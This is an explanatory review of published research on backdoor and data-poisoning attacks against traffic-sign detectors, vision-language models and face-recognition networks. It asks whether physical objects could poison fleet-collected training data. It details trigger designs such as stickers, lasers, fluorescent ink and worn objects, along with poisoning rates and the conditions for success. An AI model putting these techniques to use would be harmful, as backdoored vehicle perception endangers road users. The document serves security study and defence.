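# Poisoning fleet-collected training data with objects placed in the physical world

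## Backdoors, data-collection fleets and what an attacker controls

Makers of driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars and robots train their software partly on recordings that vehicles and robots collect in everyday use. Anything in view can end up in them. For example, someone might put a small yellow sticker on a stop sign at a busy junction. Over a few weeks, many passing cars would film the sign, and some of the clips might go back to a manufacturer to train the next version of its software. Could that person, without access to the manufacturer's computers, cause future cars to misread stop signs that carry the same sticker while reading every other sign correctly?

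A planted fault like this is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. The model otherwise works normally. A sticker is a physical trigger, meaning a real object or marking in front of the camera rather than pixels edited into an image file. A scene-only attacker can change the scene but cannot touch files, labels or training. Few published experiments restrict the attacker that far, so it matters what the attacker could access in each one.

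### How training plants a backdoor

Software that reads traffic signs is typically a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. In supervised training, developers supply many images together with the right answer for each (its label), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's answers come close to the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, wrote the aim as

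$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $z_i$ its label, $F_\Theta$ the network with parameters $\Theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the network's answer lies from the label. Nothing in this sum defines a stop sign. All the network has is images and labels, and any visible feature that helps to match one to the other will do, whether or not a human would consider it relevant.

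To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds $m$ images that contain the trigger to $n$ clean ones and gives all $m$ the same false label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, split the resulting training loss into two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

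The clean loss covers ordinary images $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$. The attack loss covers the trigger images $x'_j$, all of which carry the target label $y_t$, such as "speed limit". A network whose parameters make both losses small classifies plain stop signs as stop signs and stickered ones as speed limits. Reducing one loss hardly interferes with reducing the other, because the sticker rarely appears outside the attacker's images. In the face-recognition models that Wenger and colleagues trained, the clean loss changed in much the same way during training with a backdoor as without one, so a developer who monitored only that loss would have had no sign of the attack.

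Research on these attacks often uses two measures. The injection rate is the poisoned share of all training examples, $m/(n+m)$, for $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output. A high success rate is of little use to an attacker if the model also fails on ordinary images, since the developer would then reject it. Gu and colleagues therefore required a backdoored model to reach the accuracy that its user demands on held-out clean images. They explained why this is possible by describing two parallel networks, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that lets the trigger detector override the sign classifier. An attacker usually cannot add a second network to someone else's design, but training on poisoned examples can find parameters that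 make a single network do both tasks.

### Stickers that fool an unaltered model

Stickers on stop signs are better known from an attack that involves no poisoning. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a sign classifier on unpoisoned data, then computed a graffiti-like pattern of black and white stickers that it would misread. With the stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer for every laboratory image and for 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

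This is a test-time attack (also called "evasion", or an adversarial example). It exploits an error that the model already makes, so the attacker needs no access to training. The attacker does need some knowledge of the model, or of a similar one, to compute a pattern that causes the error. Gu and colleagues note in a footnote that a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, even an ordinary sticky note, whereas a test-time attacker is limited to patterns that a network trained on clean data already gets wrong. A car misreading a stickered sign is therefore not evidence of a backdoor by itself. One would have to show that a model trained without the planted recordings reads the same sign correctly.

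Test-time attacks keep appearing. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that repeated black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. But success against research models is weak evidence that an attack will work on cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, stand-in model and vehicle. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although they succeeded every time against one commercial function.

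A likely reason for the gap is that commercial systems, once they have detected a sign, retain its type and position until the car has passed. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when a detection could occur, and the same would be true of a backdoor that made stop signs disappear. Retention would help a backdoor that created a false sign, since a single false detection could be enough.

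Poisoning normally requires more access than evasion. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, judge that evasion can take as little as a line of sight to the vehicle, while poisoning usually requires either insider-level access to data and model systems or a long time near the target hardware. An attacker who could poison training data just by placing objects in the scene would be an exception, because they could have an insider's lasting effect on the model without either kind of access. Whether such an attack is possible depends on how recordings become training examples.

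### The fleet loop

The process is a loop. A vehicle's cameras and other sensors record as it drives, and software on the vehicle, called an upload filter, selects which recordings to send back for training. People or programs label what the recordings show, developers train a new model on the result, and the manufacturer sends that model out to vehicles, which continue recording. Robots can feed a similar loop. In *BADControl*, a 2026 study of vehicle controllers, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues note that manufacturers depend on large amounts of data from fleets and outside suppliers. Companies run these steps differently, and a planted object has to get through all of them before it can influence a model.

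### Scene, image files and labels

An attacker can intervene in this loop at three places: the scene in front of the camera, the recorded files, and the labels. Controlling one does not give the attacker control of the others. A person with a sticker controls a small part of the scene. Someone who has broken into a data store may be able to alter or add images, and a dishonest annotator can label a picture of a stop sign "speed limit" without changing the image.

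The classification of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists control of training data as one capability, which it defines as inserting or modifying training samples, and treats control of labels separately. The list of capabilities does not include an attacker who only rearranges the physical world that the cameras film, and most experiments also leave this attacker out.

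Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious contractor who trained the model for the victim and could change the images, labels and training procedure. With that control, the attacker made the classifier classify stop signs with stickers on them as speed limit signs. Wenger and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who photographs people actually wearing the trigger object and submits the photographs with false labels, but has no further control over training. Because the pixels are genuine, this is close to scene control, but the attacker also controls the labels, and the attack depends mostly on that.

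In several recent studies, the attacker alters the data files but not the labels. *BadDreamer* (2026) concerns video world models, which predict how a road scene will continue and pass that prediction to the software that chooses the car's path. The attacker adds a small fraction of poisoned video sequences to the training data, aiming to make the model predict a clear road when a scene contains the trigger, but cannot alter the recorded driving actions that later serve as labels. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) deals with systems that learn to copy recorded demonstrations. Its attacker has complete access to the dataset but leaves the demonstrated actions unchanged. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) reports that software generating extra training samples from a poisoned public dataset can increase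 the number of poisoned samples, without further effort from the attacker.

When a paper's abstract calls a backdoor attack "physical", the word may refer only to how the backdoor is activated. Burbano and colleagues activate theirs with patches on the road or with another car that speeds up and slows down in a set pattern, but they plant it beforehand by altering recorded measurements. They suggest that an attacker could do this by compromising the data loggers of test vehicles or by corrupting a data supplier. Attackers who change only the scene during data collection are much rarer in this literature. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes one who operates roadside billboards in a driving simulator while an honest person labels the traffic lights.

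### False labels and correct labels

Poisoning is false-label ("dirty-label" in the literature) when the trigger images carry a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and correct-label ("clean-label") when every label is true. The effect of the sticker at the junction depends on which kind of poisoning is used.

Suppose the clips of the stickered sign reach the manufacturer and an honest annotator labels them "stop". In the two-part loss above, the target label $y_t$ is now the true label, so the attack loss becomes more clean loss. Training on these images teaches the model that stickered stop signs are stop signs, which should, if anything, make it harder to confuse. The person with the sticker has in effect supplied a crude version of adversarial training, a standard defence against test-time attacks in which, as NIST describes it, developers add manipulated images with their correct labels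 to the training set.

Correctly labeled images might still teach the model a different fault. If the sticker appears only on stop signs, the model could come to associate the sticker with "stop" and then read "stop" wherever the sticker appears, for instance on a speed-limit sign. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested the general form of this idea in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by adding a trigger only to images that truly belonged to the target class. It mostly failed. Even with the trigger on 25% of the target class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class.

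This happens because training adjusts a model's parameters more for images it gets wrong than for images it already gets right. A stop sign is easy to recognise from its shape, colour and lettering, so the loss on a stickered stop sign is soon close to zero, and further training does little to make the model rely on the sticker. Turner and colleagues got the attack to work by first distorting the images enough to make them hard for a model to classify, but not enough to make their labels look wrong to a person. Training on these harder images led the model to rely on the trigger. But the distortions were edits to image files, which a scene-only attacker cannot make.

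An attacker who controls the files has reason to use correct labels, because false ones are easy to notice. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled trigger images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean examples, and used it to rank the 50,000 by how badly each image fitted its label. A person who looked through about 300 of the worst-fitting images would have found around 20 of the poisoned ones. A scene-only attacker doesn't have this choice, because they have no access to the labels.

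A scene-only attack therefore works only if clips of the planted object enter the training set and the object leads the trained model to predict something false. Placing the object guarantees neither. The upload filter may discard every clip that shows it. If some clips get through, the attacker still cannot edit the labels, and must either use an object that misleads the labelling process or arrange a coincidence and later break it, as with the billboards.

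Occasional labelling errors would probably not be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the stickered stop signs is labelled "speed limit", the rest are labelled "stop", and nothing else in the images distinguishes the two groups. Cross-entropy, the loss that Wenger and colleagues used, is then smallest when the model assigns "speed limit" a probability of $q$, so the model's top prediction becomes "speed limit" only once $q$ exceeds one half. Real networks differ from this idealised case, partly because they can memorise single images and partly because views of a sign vary in distance, angle and light. Still, the calculation suggests that the errors would have to be systematic, at least under some recognisable condition such as dusk or long range.

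### Known incidents

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone poisoning a vehicle's training data, through objects in the scene or by any other route. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a review led from the European Commission's research centre, found "no known incidents of poisoning attacks from media or prior research". The review also graded published attacks by how close each came to real traffic. Of the six lines of poisoning work in its overview, five had been tested only on models for driving or traffic tasks, with no vehicle involved, and one, a backdoor in lane detection, had been tested on a small test vehicle. A brief search of research papers, news and the wider web in early December 2026 found no later confirmed case involving a vehicle.

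Poisoning has been reported for other kinds of AI. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a covert trade in China that feeds false data and backdoors into large AI models. The entry's summary is AI-generated. The entry concerns language models and other generative systems, whose training text an outsider can influence just by publishing.

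The lack of vehicle cases is weaker evidence of safety than a clean record usually is, because backdoors are easy to overlook. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a backdoored model remains highly accurate on ordinary inputs and that the defender does not know the trigger. If a car with such a model ran a stop sign, investigators would have little reason to suspect a sticker in a years-old training clip, and they would need the manufacturer's training data to check.

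## Traffic-sign experiments with stickers and ink

The sign detector that Gu and colleagues backdoored also misread a real stop sign with an ordinary yellow Post-it note on it. But they did not use the Post-it to train the detector.

### Pasted triggers and one Post-it note

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with each sign boxed and labelled, and sorted the signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Their detector was Faster R-CNN, a leading design at the time, which consists of three networks. The first turns the image into a map of visual features, the second proposes regions that might contain a sign, and the third decides whether each region contains a sign and, if so, which kind. The researchers left this design unchanged, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing unusual.

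BadNets tested a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. Software pasted the trigger into copies of existing images, using the box around the sign to position and scale it. It could not tilt the trigger to match a sign seen at an angle, because the dataset did not record angles.

For the targeted attack, Gu and colleagues then relabeled every stop sign with a trigger as "speed limit". For the random attack, they gave every sign with a trigger a random wrong label. They trained six networks, one for each combination of trigger and attack.

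The targeted attack made the detector classify 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, along with 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower, so the choice of picture made little difference. The networks poisoned with the square, bomb and flower averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poison.

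Those averages obscure a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the class used for the false labels. Accuracy on these signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A developer who checked each class separately might well have noticed the larger drop.

Gu and colleagues report that, in the random attack, the backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs carrying the yellow square. A clean network correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the square and 90.0% of signs without it, so covering part of the sign explains only a little of the drop in accuracy.

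In a much smaller street test, Gu and colleagues stuck a standard yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, photographed it and removed the note. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, they call this the first real-world demonstration of such an attack. The evidence is one sign and one published photograph, and they do not report how a clean network classified the same picture. The note alone probably did not cause the error, though, since the clean network correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with a pasted yellow square.

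The photograph is decent evidence that a real object can activate a backdoor learned from pasted pixels, but not that someone could plant the backdoor from the street. The network learned the false association because a person with access to the files had labelled stop signs "speed limit". If the same images had been labelled correctly, they would have worked against the attack.

Gu and colleagues also do not give an injection rate for the signs. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, the smallest poisoned share they tried was 10% of the training set, which is a lot of images for an attacker who relies on passing cars to collect them.

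### Does a backdoor survive retraining?

Developers often start from an existing model and adjust it with their own data, which is called fine-tuning or transfer learning. If a manufacturer built each software release on the previous one, an attacker would need to plant a backdoor only once, provided it survived fine-tuning.

Gu and colleagues tested this by simulating a customer who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to classify Swedish signs into five classes. The customer keeps the early layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean US model. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network adapted from the clean model. The backdoor survived in a weaker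 form, since the trigger still caused extra errors but no longer produced one chosen error.

Gu and colleagues traced the backdoor's survival to three groups of neurons in the last feature-extracting layer. These neurons were active only when the trigger was in the image, and the customer's retraining did not change that layer.

The paper's abstract gives a larger drop, 25%, which appears to come from a strengthened version of the attack. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on trigger images and to 68.3% on clean images. An attacker needs direct access to the model's parameters to do this.

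In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a "latent" backdoor to keep producing a chosen wrong answer after fine-tuning. Their attacker publishes a base model for German signs and waits for a customer to adapt it to US signs. The attacker wants the customer's model to classify any image containing the trigger as a stop sign, but never sees the customer's data.

A conventional backdoor ties the trigger to an output label, and the customer throws the output layer away. Yao and colleagues instead tied the trigger to the pattern of activity that a stop sign produces inside the network. Their training loss was

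$$J(\theta; x, y) = \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K}(A(x)),\, \phi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on an image $x$ with its true label $y$. In the second, $A(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, $F_\theta^{K}$ is the output of the network's $K$-th layer, and $\phi$ is the typical output of that layer for real stop signs. $D$ measures the difference between the layer's output for $A(x)$ and $\phi$, and $\lambda$ weights that difference. Once the second term is small, the later layers receive nearly the same input from any sign with the trigger as from a stop sign. The attacker then restores the original output layer and releases the model.

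The customer unknowingly completes the attack by training the last layers on clean, correctly labelled images. Those layers learn to output "stop" for the pattern that stop signs produce in the earlier layers, and the trigger produces the same pattern.

In what they call a real-world test, Yao and colleagues photographed stop signs on US streets with smartphones and used the pictures to build the backdoor. The customer's model then classified every test image with the trigger as a stop sign. When they used only one photograph, the attack's average success rate was 67.1%. German stop signs look much like American ones, which may have made the task easier.

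The trigger was a computed pattern in a small square. Software pasted it into the test images, and it was never physically present in the street. Randomly generated patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time, so an ordinary sticky note would probably have worked poorly.

The attack also depends on how much of the model the customer retrains. In a face-recognition version, the success rate fell to 0% when the customer retrained any layer before the one where the attacker had placed the backdoor. Yao and colleagues note that customers who rely on fine-tuning usually have too few images to retrain the whole model. A company with a large fleet is much less likely to be short of images.

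### Real triggers in place of pasted ones

Yao (2020) concludes in a doctoral dissertation that attackers who want to fool a car on the road must use physical objects as triggers, because they cannot edit the images from its camera. Experiments are needed to show whether a model trained on triggers pasted into images will also respond to real ones, and a test with a single Post-it is not enough.

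In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied backdoor attacks on several detector designs, using real objects as triggers. According to the paper *BadDet+* (2026), they showed that attacks with synthetic triggers generalise poorly to the physical world, including traffic signs.

Doan and colleagues also developed their own attack method, called Morphing, and put demonstration videos online. In some of them, a real trigger causes a detector to report give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. In others, the detector misses stop signs and give-way signs. A physical trigger can therefore work on moving footage as well as in a single photograph, but an attacker can't count on simple pasting to achieve this.

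Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LaserGuider*, tested a different trigger, a spot of laser light on the sign. In their scenario, the attacker posts a poisoned dataset online for developers to download. The researchers drew artificial laser spots on copies of 806 of the 16,130 training images, about 5%, and changed the labels to "stop and yield". To test the attack, they pointed real lasers at signs on Chinese city streets and took 676 photographs with a phone from 5 to 30 metres away.

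Success rates for the three lasers were 90.5%, 93.2% and 95.3%. A model trained on clean data never gave the attackers' chosen answer to these photographs, so the backdoor was responsible. But before Xu and colleagues tuned the appearance of the artificial spots, success was below 40%. They scored each candidate setting on the same photographs they used for the final success rates, so an attacker facing new signs and new lighting would probably do somewhat worse.

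In a follow-up test, Xu and colleagues replaced between 10 and 50 of the artificial training examples with photographs of real laser spots. The success rate was lower every time. They attribute this to the wider range of appearances that drawn spots can cover. The result is directly relevant to a scene-only attacker, whose trigger images would all be genuine recordings.

This result gives some reason to doubt that real recordings of a trigger would poison a model more effectively than images with the trigger pasted in. The evidence is only suggestive, because the photographs made up a small part of the poisoned images, and a fleet might film a trigger in more varied conditions than two people with a phone.

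### Fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp

A sticker stays visible on the sign, and people can trace a laser beam to its source. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems with fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. They shaped the trigger like a heart so that people would take it for graffiti.

Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, uploads the finished model to a public platform, and can reach the sign beforehand to apply the ink. Someone who only paints signs has less access. The researchers photographed the glowing ink at various distances and under various lighting conditions, and used video software to generate the appearances in between. They then pasted the resulting hearts onto signs in two public datasets, one German and one Chinese. The trigger pixels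 came from photographs of real ink or from software imitating it, but the researchers added them to the training images by editing files.

Yuan and colleagues used different false labels for each of three goals. To hide a sign, they labelled it as no sign. To create a sign, they put the heart on a blank white panel and labelled that "stop". To cause a misreading, they labelled every sign with the heart "stop". The misreading attack would make a car stop for no reason, while hiding a stop sign could make it drive through a junction without stopping.

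Yuan and colleagues attacked two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the newer YOLOv11, and two vision-language models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Its training examples contain written answers instead of class labels, so the researchers used another language model to rewrite those answers. For example, a description of a speed-limit sign became a description of a stop sign with advice to stop immediately.

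The physical test used 104 photographs of inked signs 60 centimetres across, taken with the phone camera and the lamp both 5 metres from the signs. The attack succeeded on at least 98 of the 104 photographs (94.23%) for every combination of goal, dataset and model. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary signs fell by an average of 0.14 percentage points. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the attack's success rate exceeded 79% once poisoned examples made up more than 4% of the training data.

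Yuan and colleagues then varied one condition at a time, using the attack that causes a misreading. Larger hearts worked better. Moving the heart from the upper half of the sign to the centre raised the success rate by an average of 0.91 percentage points, or about one photograph in 104. They still kept it in the upper half because a heart in the centre would cover the sign's main content and attract attention.

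Distance mattered far more. Success fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, because the sign took up too little of the image. The lamp's position made almost no difference up to 5 metres, but the attack could fail when the lamp was more than 20 metres away.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the limit on camera distance does little to reduce the threat, since a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. This may overstate the threat, because a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds and may have recognised the sign correctly well before coming that close. If the car retains detected signs, like the commercial ones that Wang and colleagues tested, a late failure to detect the sign might have no effect.

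Bright surroundings also weakened the attack. The main test took place with 1,000 lux of light falling on the sign. At 3,000 lux, the brightest level Yuan and colleagues report, the success rate dropped to between 84% and 90%, depending on the model. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux. They report 91% to 96% in sunny weather, but do not give the light level on the sign for that test.

They also acknowledge that they tested the recognition software alone and not a complete vehicle.

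### A trigger that ordinary recordings would miss

The ink shows only under the lamp, which makes it hard to notice but also a poor way to poison a fleet's data. If someone inks a stop sign and leaves without keeping the lamp on it, passing cars record a plain stop sign, annotators label it "stop", and the clips join the training set as clean examples. The ink isn't visible in the images, so the model can't learn to associate it with a wrong answer.

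The attacker would have to light the heart while cars that might upload clips were passing, often enough to get a useful number of recordings of the glowing heart into the data. The attacker would have to stay nearby or leave a lamp in place, which would give up much of the secrecy the ink was meant to provide. Drivers and anyone who labelled the clips could see the heart. The labels would probably still be correct, because people can recognise a stop sign with a red heart on it.

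Yuan and colleagues do not face this difficulty, since their attacker trains the model and needs the lamp only later, to activate the backdoor. A laser has the same drawback as the ink, because someone has to aim it whenever a car passes. A plain sticker is better suited to planting because every passing camera films it without further effort until someone removes it.

The table compares four of these attacks. In none of them did a vehicle's own recording of a planted trigger enter the training data.

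| Study | How the trigger entered training | Who set the labels | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Software pasted a square, bomb or flower into image files | The attacker, falsely | One published photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note |
| Yao and colleagues | The attacker trained a base model on images with a pasted, computed pattern | The attacker for the base model and the customer for the final one, both truthfully | Photographs of real stop signs helped build the backdoor; the trigger existed only as pixels |
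| Xu and colleagues | Software drew laser spots on image files; one follow-up test added 10 to 50 real photographs | The attacker, falsely | 676 photographs of signs with real laser spots |
| Yuan and colleagues | Software pasted photographed and simulated ink into image files | The attacker, through false labels or rewritten answers | 104 photographs of inked signs under an ultraviolet lamp, plus tests of distance, light and weather |

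## Face-recognition experiments with worn objects

The models in the traffic-sign experiments learned their triggers almost entirely from edited image files. Face-recognition researchers have more often trained on photographs of the real object, which are closer to what a scene-only attacker could supply. A volunteer can put on a trigger in seconds. A face-recognition network takes a picture of a face and outputs a name. The attacker usually wants impersonation, where the network identifies anyone wearing the object as one chosen person, perhaps an employee with access to a locked building.

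### Two pairs of glasses

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the network or the rest of its training data but can add a few images labeled with the wrong person's name. They envisioned an insider or intruder on a company's data-collection team, who would control both the picture and the label of every image they added.

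In most of their experiments, the researchers edited image files. They pasted a picture of glasses onto faces, labeled the results with the target person's name, and added them to a collection of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. Pasting on a different pair of glasses never activated the backdoor.

The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the collection, but that figure understates how much poisoning the attack required. Some people had far more pictures than others, so Chen and colleagues balanced the training by drawing 90 images of each person in every pass through the data. The poisoned share of the target person's images therefore probably mattered more than the share of the whole set. The average person had fewer than 500 images, so 57 extra ones would have been at least a tenth of a typical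 target's total.

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used a real pair of sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses. They photographed five friends in each pair from five angles, which gave 50 unedited pictures. For each pair, they left out one friend at a time and added the 20 photographs of the other four to the training set under the target's name. They then tested the network on the five photographs of the friend left out, whose face was not in the training data.

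The real photographs alone were generally not enough, so Chen and colleagues added up to 180 edited images with a faint copy of the glasses blended in. With the sunglasses, 20 real and 20 edited images produced a 100% success rate for two of the five friends, but the rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses worked less well. With 80 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on at least one of each person's five photographs, but for one friend it succeeded on only two of the five with 200 images, even when the edited glasses were fully opaque.

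Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a second network, retraining only its last layer. With just the 20 real photographs as poison, the attack succeeded on 100% of the test photographs of one friend in reading glasses. So a backdoor can come entirely from unedited pictures of a real object, at least in a favourable case. But there were only five test photographs per person, and each one changes the result by 20 percentage points.

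### Seven objects on ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues considered these results mixed and collected a much larger set of photographs. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one an outline, the other filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers used a phone to take 3,205 pictures, 2,670 with a trigger and 535 without.

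To build a poisoned training set, the researchers chose one object and one target volunteer, then labeled a random selection of photographs showing that object with the target's name. For example, a photograph of a different volunteer wearing a bandana could be labeled as the target.

Since 535 clean photographs are too few to train a large network from scratch, Wenger and colleagues started from VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50 networks that they had already trained on large face datasets. They replaced the last layer of each network and fine-tuned the last two layers. They also flipped, rotated and shifted the training images to add variety. They ran every attack ten times, with each volunteer as the target once, and averaged the results.

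The table gives those averages at an injection rate of 25%. Each cell lists the attack success rate first, then accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 96% / 90% | 98% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 95% / 92% | 99% / 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 95% / 93% | 99% / 90% |
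| White tape | 98% / 98% | 81% / 94% | 95% / 97% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 98% / 94% | 99% / 100% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 85% / 63% | 58% / 89% |

With six of the seven objects, all three backdoored networks gave the target's name more than 90% of the time, except DenseNet with white tape. With earrings, the seventh object, the rate was between 58% and 85%. Networks without a backdoor gave the target's name about 10% of the time, as expected by chance with ten people.

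Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary photographs as negligible. That is fair for VGG16, but less so for the other two networks, where several triggers reduced accuracy from 99% or 100% to between 90% and 94%. A developer with a clean model for comparison would probably notice the drop. The sunglasses reduced accuracy the least, by at most one percentage point in any network.

Success also depended on the injection rate, the share of training photographs that were poisoned. In VGG16, the success rate for the six working triggers rose quickly with the injection rate and then levelled off at 98% or more. Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. With earrings, the success rate reached only 80% at an injection rate of 40%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs had by then dropped to about 75%.

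These injection rates are high, and the dataset is small. The training set contained 80% of the clean photographs, about 430, so an injection rate of 25% means adding roughly 140 poisoned ones. A typical volunteer had only about 43 clean photographs in the training set, so the false pictures of the target would have outnumbered the true ones by about three to one. A developer who looked through the target's folder could hardly miss them.

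The test was also easier than Chen and colleagues' in one way. Wenger and colleagues tested each backdoor on photographs they had not used for poisoning, but these showed the same ten volunteers, so the network had already been trained on each face with the trigger and the false name. This may partly explain the higher and steadier success rates. The experiment does not show how well the trigger would work for someone who was not in the poisoned photographs.

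*Supplementary Materials for "Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World"* reports tests under harder conditions. Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and the attack succeeded on 95% of the still images of their faces taken from the video. Attacks using the sunglasses or the bandana succeeded more than 95% of the time on networks that recognised up to 500 people. The larger triggers also remained effective when the researchers blurred or compressed the test images or added noise to them.

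### A sticker on household objects

Road footage contains few close-up portraits, so the small test that Wenger and colleagues ran on objects is especially relevant here. They took 120 clean pictures for each of nine classes, including coffee mugs, backpacks and running shoes, from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They then put a yellow smiley sticker on similar objects around them and took 40 photographs per class. The attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean images both levelled off at around 90% once the injection rate passed 5% to 10%, well below the rate needed for faces.

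This comparison is flawed because every picture with the sticker came from the researchers' surroundings, while every clean picture came from ImageNet. The network could have learned to recognise their rooms or camera, and the sticker might have contributed little. Testing the network on photographs of the same objects in the same rooms without the sticker would have settled this, but Wenger and colleagues do not report doing so. The face experiments are much better evidence that the object itself was responsible, because the same volunteers appeared with and without the trigger.

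### Objects that activate the backdoor by accident

Ordinary objects make convenient triggers, but similar objects that other people own can also activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories that were not the trigger, such as hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. A developer who saw the model identify everyone in a hat as the same person would soon suspect a problem.

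The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean photographs, and the network had learned from those correctly labelled pictures that glasses in general do not indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. This may also explain why the wrong glasses never worked for Chen and colleagues, whose far larger collection probably included many people in glasses.

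An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor less likely to respond to objects that resemble its trigger. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas, accidental activations became much rarer, though they did not stop completely. A fleet would collect similar pictures without the attacker's help, because it films many signs with ordinary stickers and graffiti. If those clips were labelled correctly, they would make a backdoor more specific to one sticker.

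### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about as big as the face tattoos, which worked well, so size probably did not explain why the earrings worked poorly. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' location was the cause. They used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's decision. In a network trained with the earring trigger, the maps highlighted facial features whether or not the person wore earrings.

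They then edited the photographs to move the trigger. The attack succeeded less often as they moved the earring away from the centre of the face, retraining the network at each position. In another test, they placed the earring in the middle of the face and moved the sunglasses and bandana to the neck. The table shows the results for the three networks.

| Network and trigger | Success, on face | Success, off face | Accuracy, on face | Accuracy, off face |
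|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| VGG16, bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| VGG16, sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| ResNet50, earrings | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| ResNet50, bandana | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| ResNet50, sunglasses | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| DenseNet, earrings | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| DenseNet, bandana | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| DenseNet, sunglasses | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

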